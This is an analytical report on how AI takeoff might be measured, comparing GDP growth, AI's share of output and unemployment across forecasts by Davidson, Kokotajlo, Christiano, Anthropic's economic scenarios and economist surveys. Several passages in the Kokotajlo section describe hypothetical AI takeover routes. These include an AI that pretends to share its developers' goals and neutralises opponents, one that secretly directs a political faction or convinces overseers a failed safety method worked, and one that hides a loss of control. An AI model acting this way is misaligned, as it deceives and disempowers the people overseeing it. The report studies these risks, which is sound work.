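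None of the five milestones requires AI to make up a large share of GDP. If the AI Futures forecasters are right, much of the takeoff could happen while that share is still tiny. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate grew tenfold a year from its August 2026 level of $105 billion, it would reach about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027, less than 2 percent of world GDP.

Kokotajlo expects mass unemployment to come after superintelligence. In an interview summarised in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*), he describes companies automating coding and AI research, AI then improving itself until it becomes superintelligent, and a wave of unemployment starting between 2028 and 2030. If events happen in that order, takeoff would be over by the time 30 to 50 percent of the workforce was out of work.

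In a simpler forecast, the scenario and human-level AI arrive at about the same time. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. On that path, revenue would go from 30 to 50 percent of today's world GDP in about four months. Kokotajlo gives this method some weight in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but the group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

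The scenario could also happen without this kind of takeoff. AI could do 40 percent of the economy's work while people still chose the experiments at AI companies. An automated coder would probably exist by then, because software is one of the first things AI companies automate. But if AI's research taste stopped improving, superintelligence might not follow for decades.

### When AI can do the work but people still do it

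AI's share of GDP depends on how much companies and governments use it, so Davidson's measure of AI's *impact* fits the scenario better than his measure of capability. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he suggests that impact probably matters more than capability but is harder to forecast. Even if the scenario passes $5 trillion a year, where his takeoff interval starts, the interval doesn't end until growth becomes about ten times faster or AI causes a comparable transformation.

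If AI does what its developers intend, Davidson expects it to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent. New technologies usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth, and Davidson expects resistance of the kind Benjamin Jones described, as well as caution about letting AI make important decisions. Physical equipment is also a limit, because in his model even unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP only about fourfold without more machines or better technology.

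Suppose AI becomes able to do 20 percent of tasks at the start of 2028 and all of them at the start of 2031. Suppose also that companies use it for 20 percent of tasks at the start of 2029, and that this share rises steadily to 95 percent by the start of 2039.

| Start of year | Tasks AI could do | Tasks AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | under 20% |
| 2029 | 47% | 20% |
| 2031 | 100% | 35% |
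| 2033 | 100% | 50% |
| 2039 | 100% | 95% |

AI does 40 percent of tasks in the autumn of 2031, several months after the capabilities takeoff ends. AI's share would also be 40 percent in a country where it couldn't do any more of the work. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to test AI on the jobs people still do. If it could do them well and cheaply, then laws, habits or a shortage of equipment would be limiting its use.

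AI can change an AI company much more than it changes the wider economy. If METR is right, AI has already made Anthropic's research much faster. By Davidson's rule of thumb, AI has automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks when it adds about $500 billion a year to world GDP, so today's generative AI market of about $200 billion would correspond to only 0.4 percent. The true figure could be around 4 percent if AI does the work for a tenth of the wage. The gap between Anthropic and the wider economy exists partly because AI still can't do many other jobs. It is also partly a delay in deployment, since AI companies' own staff build the systems and can use them first, with fewer obstacles than a hospital or a bank would face.

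Impact can also grow faster than capability. AI companies might keep their best systems for research until those systems are superhuman, then release them to the whole economy at once. Very capable AI could also help overcome the obstacles that kept earlier systems out of use, for example by persuading regulators to allow it.

Davidson estimates a chance of about 15 percent that AI becomes able to disempower humanity before its work outside AI research adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, which is about 2.5 percent of world GDP. People could therefore lose control of AI long before it produced 30 percent of GDP or put a third of the workforce out of work.

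## Kokotajlo's argument that GDP is the wrong measure

If people could lose control of AI while it was still a small part of the economy, economic growth may be a poor measure of takeoff. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes this case against Christiano's doubling test and against definitions of transformative AI based on growth. His argument has four steps:

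1. The date that matters most is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.
2. Advances in AI cause both the point of no return and faster growth.
3. The two may require different AI abilities.
4. Each may follow those abilities after a different delay.

He concludes that either could come years before the other.

### Why people might lose control first

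Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* uses career planning to explain the point of no return. Someone who spends years training to work on AI safety has to finish while there is still time to make AI safer. That time may run out long before AI controls anything, for example when a company finishes training a dangerous system that nobody recognises as dangerous. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually, so the "point" is probably an extended period.

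Kokotajlo doubts that anything except AI could greatly speed up world growth within about twenty years. Growth is therefore a late effect of AI progress, and he compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than people in many jobs, as well as new products, robots and factories. Gaining power might require much less. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could secretly direct a political faction. If the method meant to make it safe has failed, it might only need to persuade the people in charge that the method worked, and some respected experts will probably be saying so already.

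Kokotajlo suggests several other routes. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies can no longer deal with AI's risks. Someone might also use AI to cause a global catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up the world economy.

The four steps show only that the order is uncertain, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. His stronger claim, that the point of no return will probably come first, depends on how plausible these routes are. An AI that can outwit a government can presumably do a lot of valuable work too, so the claim depends mostly on high costs and slow deployment delaying its economic impact. Davidson puts the chance of AI that could disempower humanity while its economic impact is still small at 15 percent, which suggests that the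 early loss of control Kokotajlo describes is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

### Five signs of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposes judging a takeoff by five conditions in the *crucial period*, the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. The more fully they hold, the slower the takeoff.

| Condition | What it means | What the scenario implies |
|---|---|---|
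| Warning shots | Smaller AI failures happen before a catastrophic one, and people can learn from them | Unknown, though widely used AI has more chances to fail visibly |
| Heterogeneity | The important AI systems differ from one another | Unknown, because copies of one model could do all the work |
| Risk awareness | Many more people are worried about the danger from AI | Likely, though they may worry about jobs more than control |
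| Many competing actors | Several projects have advanced AI | Unknown, because one company could supply everyone |
| Craziness | Important changes happen fast and the world looks strange | Likely, unless the change took decades |

The last column applies only if AI reaches 30 to 50 percent of GDP before the point of no return. Kokotajlo gives no thresholds, so two people could disagree about whether the same events were a slow takeoff. After readers suggested adding how well the parties cooperate and how easily they could have foreseen the dangers, he agreed that the list was incomplete.

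### Two counterexamples to the doubling test

Kokotajlo describes a takeoff that is slow by his definition but fast by Christiano's. Companies invent robots and self-driving cars that could raise growth, but take several years to deploy them widely. Meanwhile, weaker AI earns large profits and causes some alarming failures, many developers compete, and everyone is worried. Then someone builds an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It can neutralise its opponents much faster than companies can deploy their robots, so the point of no return comes while growth is still normal. AI research speeds up soon afterwards, and world growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without passing through a four-year doubling.

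In his opposite example, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over all the country's major computing centres. They quickly build a human-level AI that is good at science and at predicting people, but an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so it can profitably replace very few workers. It still neutralises its opponents quickly. The economy changes slowly because the AI is expensive, computing power is scarce and the AI has to get round restrictions on its use. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, although people had little warning and one project was far ahead.

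Both stories are consistent, so growth and loss of control don't have to occur together. Kokotajlo thinks the two definitions would still usually agree to some extent, and the stories don't show how often the definitions would disagree.

### The European conquests

As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers had conquered much of the world before world economic growth accelerated. By his account, they directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. He thinks it was already fairly clear in 1700 that Europeans would dominate, and that other peoples could do little to prevent it.

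Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. In an earlier post, *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that small, disunited forces sometimes conquered large territories with only somewhat better technology and strategy than their opponents.

One critic of this history replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population took about 500 years to double after the year 1000, then more than doubled in the next 200. World population also grew about twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo answered that, in his figures for world output, an observer would first have noticed a new trend in 1700, and that by then the outcome was settled. But he accepted that the case supported his argument less than he had thought.

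The timing of the conquests is also a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and about 85 percent just before the First World War, according to Milestone Documents' *Origins and Modes*. They therefore acquired more than half of that 85 percent after industrialisation had begun. Kokotajlo could reply that the later conquests were already inevitable in 1700, but this is hard to test, and China's economy at that time was much larger than any European state's.

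Disease is another difficulty, because epidemics devastated the peoples Cortés and Pizarro fought. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso de Albuquerque, who built Portugal's empire in the Indian Ocean. A critic responded that Afonso mostly captured trading ports, a much smaller feat than conquering a civilisation.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It shows that power can shift greatly while world growth changes little, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this is with AI.

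### Christiano's reply about deployment

Christiano wasn't persuaded, and according to Kokotajlo's later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano replied that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy each generation of AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives.

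We can write this disagreement as a condition. Suppose companies need D years to deploy the first AI that could noticeably raise world growth. A dangerous AI arrives G years after that first AI and causes a point of no return L years later. Growth speeds up first if:

D < G + L

If D is one year, G is two years and L is six months, growth speeds up a year and a half before the point of no return. If D is five years instead, growth speeds up two and a half years after the point of no return.

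In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that laws will make D long. He says a company could use the technology behind a world-ending AI to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end some years before regulators were due to approve the car. Flawless translation wouldn't lift legal limits on trade and migration. Christiano replies that there are many other things to build, such as solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines, and doubts that every country will refuse to build them.

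Christiano also expects deployment to get faster as AI improves. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so he thinks AI in between will take an intermediate time. This supports his argument only if that time is shorter than the time until dangerous AI arrives.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that *could* do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that it is less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it is less than ten. If dangerous AI follows within a year or two, as some forecasters expect, a delay of that length supports Kokotajlo's argument. But growth could speed up well before AI does half of all knowledge work. Kokotajlo counts world growth of about 9 percent a year as noticeably faster. If AI output triples every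 year and the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent, world growth reaches 9 percent when AI makes up only about 3 percent of the economy.

### What people can measure and bet on

GDP has an advantage over the point of no return because statisticians publish it. Christiano said that monetary value was the only general way to tell whether a technology was a big deal without endless arguments about particular cases. He suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a year before AI ended the world. The bet is lopsided because Yudkowsky couldn't win it until the world ended. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude recoveries from events such as pandemics, but agreed that 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI would look much more like Christiano's prediction than his own.

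A bet on the point of no return is harder to settle. One critic compared it to asking when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball, which depends on how strong a net you have. The point of no return likewise depends on what people could still do about AI, and they may disagree about that even afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss of influence against what people have today. That gives a baseline but doesn't determine when the point of no return occurs.

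Kokotajlo would rather work on making a relevant definition precise than use a precise definition of something less relevant. He considers AI companies' share prices a better indicator than world GDP, though still not a good one. He also agrees that GDP in the most advanced countries is more useful than world GDP, because growth will probably speed up there first.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests asking which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. The number of people employed as typists would have. Similarly, the scenario's unemployment rate could reveal a change that GDP missed, although it would not show that people had lost control.

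### The order of events in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI's abilities and revenue have grown much faster than the overall economy. In a 2026 issue of the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports an estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. He also writes that people working in AI can't reconcile the technology's abilities with normal-looking economic data, such as low unemployment and decent growth. The Stanford indicators for output and productivity growth were still neutral in July.

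A reader of the newsletter answered that GDP is a trailing indicator, so nobody should expect it to show a change in advance. This supports Kokotajlo's view that growth lags behind AI's abilities. Companies also had to reorganise, at some cost, before earlier technologies such as the electric dynamo and the computer raised productivity.

But Christiano would also expect normal growth figures while AI is small. If $200 billion of AI output tripled in a year, it would add $400 billion, or about 0.3 percent of world output. That is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. If AI output kept tripling each year, world growth would reach 9 percent after two to three years.

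The evidence also supports only part of Kokotajlo's claim, that growth comes after some advances in AI. It doesn't show that people will lose control before growth speeds up. If growth reached 9 percent while people could still correct or withdraw dangerous AI, Christiano would be right about the order. Evidence that Kokotajlo was right would be harder to recognise, because an AI that had neutralised its opponents might let people believe they were still in control.

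### What this means for the scenario

AI's share of GDP and the unemployment rate both depend on deployment, so Kokotajlo's objection applies to them as well as to growth. Deploying AI across 30 to 50 percent of the economy would probably take longer than raising world growth to 9 percent, which leaves more time for a point of no return to come first. The same two percentages could appear in any of these situations:

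| When AI reaches 40 percent of GDP | Takeoff by Kokotajlo's measure |
|---|---|
| People have already lost the ability to correct AI | The crucial period is over, and its speed depends on conditions before the loss |
| People can still correct AI but later lose that ability | The crucial period is under way, and alarm about AI makes it slower |
| People never lose that ability | AI transforms the economy without a loss of control |

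Even if people never lost control, there could have been a *potential* point of no return, such as a dangerous system that its developers caught in time. Kokotajlo's five conditions would still describe how much warning they had.

To tell these situations apart, we would need to know whether governments and companies could still replace or shut down their AI systems. The scenario would make both harder. Turning off all AI in an economy where it produces 40 percent of output would initially cut output by at least that much, and by more if other businesses relied on it. The unemployed could return to some of their old jobs, but each year fewer of them would have the skills and equipment to do so.

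## Growth and unemployment in recent models and expert forecasts

Several definitions of takeoff depend on how fast output grows while AI replaces workers, and economists have begun to estimate the two together. In the most detailed attempt, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic estimate how AI could change US growth, pay and unemployment by the start of 2030. Even their most extreme case has far less unemployment than the scenario in this report, and AI makes up a much smaller share of GDP.

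### How Anthropic's model works

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either a worker or capital (machines, software and computing power) does each task. AI can *augment* a task, so a worker gets more done, or *automate* it, which moves the task and its income from labour to capital.

The model sorts workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of US workers. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI doesn't directly affect. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people for them. Demand for other workers rises because people in a richer economy buy more buildings, repairs and meals.

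In the model, unemployment would stay at its normal level if pay adjusted at once and people could change occupation freely. But pay in cognitive occupations falls slowly, closing only half the gap each year to the level at which employers would keep everyone, so employers lay people off. Changing occupation is also hard. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move between cognitive and other occupations. In the extreme case, a laid-off cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is only about a quarter as effective as usual.

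| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Human tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Portion of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
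| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

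Without AI, growth would be 2 percent, the labour share 60 percent and unemployment 3.8 percent.

In the extreme case, AI does 30 percent of all human tasks, or nearly half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues start with AI's share at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so AI use would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to reach that level. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the dollar value of US AI production grew about as fast in 2025, though value and use are different measures.

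At 15.4 percent a year, the US economy would double in about four and a half years. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent, world growth would be about 6 percent, far below the explosive rate.

### How nearly one in five becomes one in eight

The economy-wide unemployment rate is lower than the rate for cognitive workers because other workers do well. The paper's figures imply the following changes in a labour force of 100 people.

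| | Mid-2026 | 2030, extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Working in cognitive occupations | 60 | 47 |
| Working in other occupations | 36 | 41 |
| Unemployed | 4 | 12 |

About 10 of the 12 unemployed people used to have cognitive jobs. Unemployment among other workers falls below its normal level because employers need more of them.

AI automates far more work than these numbers suggest, taking over tasks that about 26 of the 100 people used to do. Roughly 13 of the 26 find different cognitive work, 5 move to other occupations, and 8 add to unemployment. So many stay in cognitive work because Korinek and colleagues assume that people can move freely between tasks within their group. Under this assumption, an accountant whose tasks disappear can become a manager or a teacher without retraining. If such moves were hard, unemployment would be higher.

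Korinek and colleagues don't report AI's share of GDP, but their equations imply about 12 percent. By 2030 in their model, AI alone does tasks that used to earn 16 percent of GDP. Because AI does them at less than half the cost and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the tasks' share of spending shrinks. Counting all the extra output as AI's raises the figure to about a quarter of GDP.

AI's share of GDP and the unemployment rate are therefore both about 12 percent in the extreme case, less than half the 30 percent minimum the scenario requires for each. In today's labour force, 12 percent unemployment is about 20 million people.

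### What keeps unemployment from rising further

Physical work limits unemployment most. Even if nobody who left a cognitive occupation had found work in a physical one, unemployment would be about 17 percent. For unemployment to reach 30 percent without such moves, cognitive employment would have to fall by 44 percent, about twice as much as in the extreme case. For unemployment to reach 50 percent, cognitive employment would have to fall by 77 percent.

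AI's share of GDP is similarly limited. Even if AI did all cognitive work at the costs in the extreme case, the model's equations imply that its share would be about 30 percent once the displaced workers had found other jobs. Output would then be about 2.4 times its level without AI.

Unemployment also depends on how quickly pay falls. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme case with four different speeds.

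| Gap in cognitive pay remaining after a year | Cognitive pay compared with no AI | Unemployment among all workers | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 3.1% | +36.6% |
| 50% | −11.5% | 11.9% | +32.4% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 13.9% | +30.5% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 15.2% | +29.2% |

The same technology can thus cause 3 percent or 15 percent unemployment. If pay adjusts immediately, almost everyone keeps working, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. An economy could therefore change as much as the scenario describes without ever reaching the scenario's unemployment rate.

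### What the model leaves out

Robots are the most important omission, because they could take the physical jobs that displaced office workers move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. In the extreme case, AI use is still growing quickly in 2030, so 12 percent isn't necessarily the peak.

They also leave out lost demand. With Imas's numbers and assumptions, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent would cut GDP by about 17 percent. Some of that effect would add to unemployment and slow growth. They also exclude the boom in data-centre construction, which would have the opposite effect.

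In the model, AI's help with research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme case, partly because research still needs physical work and partly because better research doesn't improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low. A stronger effect would raise growth, and could also raise unemployment if it sped up automation.

The model makes displacement look milder than it would be by assuming that people who switch occupations immediately earn the full wage of their new group. Studies of displaced workers have found pay losses of 10 to 20 percent, mostly among those who change occupation. The model also omits government responses such as subsidies, public jobs or limits on AI.

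Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. Their employer sells AI, so it has reasons to present the technology as powerful and its effects as manageable. Outsiders can test other assumptions using the published equations and an online version of the model.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the guide to that online version, lists objections from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case understated what was already visible, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. According to the guide, the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself, followed by rapid adoption.

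In August 2026, the team also asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. The model's median results using these answers were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial case. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme case.

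### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Surveys can show how likely experts think the outcomes in these models are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

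Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave a probability for each. They then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, once taking all their uncertainty into account and again assuming each description came true. This separates their beliefs about AI progress from their beliefs about its economic effects.

In the rapid description, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can work in any home or factory. It has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people. The description covers only what AI can do, so participants could assume that laws or habits would delay its use.

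Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. Their median forecasts were:

| | Around 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
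| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The expected job loss appears more in labour force participation than in unemployment. With 55 percent of adults in the labour force and 6 percent of those unemployed, about 52 percent of adults would have work in 2050, compared with about 59 percent now and 31 to 43 percent in the scenario. Ageing accounts for nearly half of the fall in participation, and Karger and colleagues attribute the rest, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

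There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues' pooled version of the economists' forecasts for rapid progress gives about a 14 percent chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. With 45 percent participation and 6 percent unemployment, about 42 percent of adults would have work, which is just inside the scenario's range. Multiplying this chance by the chance of rapid progress, which is also 14 percent, gives about a 2 percent chance of both. The total probability of participation this low would be somewhat higher, because AI could also progress more slowly until 2030 and catch up later.

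#### Why the growth forecasts are so low

The survey's rapid-progress scenario assumes more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme case, since it includes robots, yet economists expect much less growth from it. Growth in the extreme case averages about 7 percent a year over the six years from 2024, while the economists' median forecast for 2025 to 2029 is 3.3 percent.

The models and forecasts differ mostly in how much people use AI. In the extreme case, AI does nearly half of cognitive work by 2030. The median economist expects that, even with rapid progress, generative AI will assist with only 24 percent of working hours by 2030 and 62 percent by 2050. Economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. Some worried that large numbers of people leaving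 work would itself reduce GDP.

Economists forecast 3.5 percent growth in 2050, when businesses will have had 20 years to adopt machines that can do most jobs as cheaply as people. A slow start doesn't fully explain that forecast, which suggests that many economists expect lasting bottlenecks or found it hard to imagine such an economy. AI experts forecast 5.3 percent growth in 2050 after rapid progress, with 8 percent unemployment and a labour share of 40 percent. No group's median forecast came close to 30 percent growth.

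Karger and colleagues find that long-run forecasts of AI's economic effects differ more because people disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that disagreement about capability was the main reason. If Karger and colleagues are right, economists would still disagree about how many people would lose their work even after proof that AI could do most jobs.

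The final sample has only 69 economists, two of them from the group the researchers had selected for being well known. Participants were younger and more often European than the full group invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in outlook between people who accept an eight-hour survey and people who decline. The survey also closed before METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so the 14 percent might be higher today.

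The economists expected policy to have small effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they thought a retraining programme would add about 2.8 million people to the labour force by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. That is about a twentieth of the smallest number of unemployed people in the scenario.

### The workshop that reached 40 percent unemployment

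One exercise did produce unemployment figures within the scenario's range. In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for Threshold 2030, a two-day workshop run by Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results.

The organisers asked participants to set aside their own expectations and write about three versions of 2030. In the least advanced, AI is a better version of the language models of 2024 and still needs directions. In the next, it beats people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but can't combine them into a whole job. In the most advanced, it is better than people at all cognitive work and can directly replace them in nearly any job.

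The 40 percent figure comes from what participants wrote about the most advanced version. They expected transport and technology jobs to disappear first and skilled physical work to last longer, and they imagined governments introducing a universal basic income. Because the organisers had assumed that AI could replace almost anyone, participants only had to judge how far employers would use it within about five years.

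Based on a comparison with Anthropic's model, about 60 percent of cognitive workers would have to be out of work for total unemployment to reach 40 percent, if only they lost their jobs and none found new ones. This is conceivable with AI that can do any cognitive job, since a displaced accountant couldn't move into management if AI did that too. But the 40 percent figure is the top of the participants' range, and they didn't calculate it from a model, so it is weak evidence of how such AI would affect unemployment.

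The same people actually expected modest changes by 2030. They predicted 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians, a small rise in global unemployment and a stable labour share. They thought infrastructure, regulation and slow-moving institutions would limit AI's use, even if its abilities grew quickly.

### Does mass displacement come with fast growth?

Higher unemployment mostly goes with faster growth in these studies.

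| Study and case | Unemployment | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress, 2050 | 6% | 3.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid progress, 2050 | 8% | 5.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, most advanced AI, 2030 | up to 40% | no figure |

The link between growth and unemployment in Anthropic's model comes partly from how the team built the scenarios. The more extreme the scenario, the more productive the team assumes AI to be. They also assume that it replaces more people, creates fewer new tasks and leaves displaced workers with more trouble finding work, though these changes don't have to accompany higher productivity or each other.

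In one calculation, Korinek and colleagues keep AI's use and productivity at the substantial level, but assume that 90 percent of that use replaces workers, that no new tasks appear and that investors are slow to add capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while workers' total income is about 7 percent lower. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

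The saving on each task makes much of the difference. For small changes, a standard approximation is:

rise in productivity ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu used this method to estimate that AI will raise US productivity by only 0.7 percent over ten years. The figure is low because he thinks most tasks exposed to AI have little value or are still too hard to automate reliably. His total implies an average saving of about 14 percent on the roughly 5 percent of output affected.

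If a saving of 14 percent instead applied to tasks worth 40 percent of GDP, productivity would rise by only about 6 percent, or 0.6 percent a year over a decade. If the displaced workers stayed unemployed, the result would be mass unemployment with little growth. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this kind of change "so-so automation", because the machines are just good enough to replace people.

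So-so automation on the scenario's scale would require AI to spread through a large part of the economy while remaining only slightly cheaper than people. Recent evidence makes that doubtful. Based on field trials and data from leading firms, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI already raises productivity by 35 to 57 percent on the tasks where people use it, equivalent to cost savings of 26 to 36 percent. The price of AI of a given quality has also been falling quickly. Buyers could still save little if a few AI companies charged nearly as much as a worker, or if people had to spend a lot of time checking AI's work.

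The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) includes a scenario, "Stalled Progress," with limited growth and a milder form of displacement. Companies automate because they can't find skilled workers, and routine jobs disappear, but most people keep their jobs. The gains stay with a few businesses and regions.

Unemployment can also reduce growth directly. In Anthropic's extreme case, GDP is 36.6 percent higher than without AI if pay for cognitive work adjusts at once, but only 29.2 percent higher if it adjusts most slowly, because idle workers produce nothing. If AI is much cheaper than people, an economy moving toward the scenario would probably grow fast, but more slowly than if displaced workers had found other jobs.

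### Evidence on jobs so far

None of this displacement is clearly visible in US totals yet, and most of the evidence of job losses concerns young workers.

In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Pay in those occupations didn't fall, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced staff. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

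Other studies make it less certain that AI is the cause. Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. A general fall in hiring could produce the same pattern. Another study found little change in the mix of occupations across the US economy.

Workers' share of US income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Economists in the survey expected a higher share, 54.3 percent, for 2030, although the two figures may be measured differently. The share has been falling for decades, and AI still does too little of the economy's work to explain much of the decline.

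Low unemployment today is compatible with all three of Anthropic's scenarios, because the scenarios barely differ until 2027. In the Axios article, Korinek says the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Rapid growth in the use of AI at work is likely to be the earliest sign of the extreme scenario, which requires that use to more than double every year. Most of the unemployment in that scenario comes later.

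## Whether one country or company could outgrow all others

A common worry about such an economy is that one country or company might pull so far ahead that the rest of the world couldn't stop it. Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The term refers only to the ability to dominate, so a cautious leader could have the advantage and never use it.

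### Fast takeoffs favour whoever is first

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose two companies are a month apart, and AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week. The first company then has superintelligence three weeks before the second has human-level AI. If takeoff instead lasts five years and both move at the same pace, a one-month gap means the two have similar systems almost all the time.

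*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of Bostrom's idea, adds that the winner of a fast takeoff might get technologies that would otherwise be decades away. But its author expects AI built like today's language models to take months or years to become far more capable than people, so several projects would probably advance side by side.

Christiano took a similar view in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book. The group discussed an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. The largest AI companies are much bigger now, but Anthropic's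 revenue run rate of $81 billion would still have to grow about 740-fold to equal half of today's world output.

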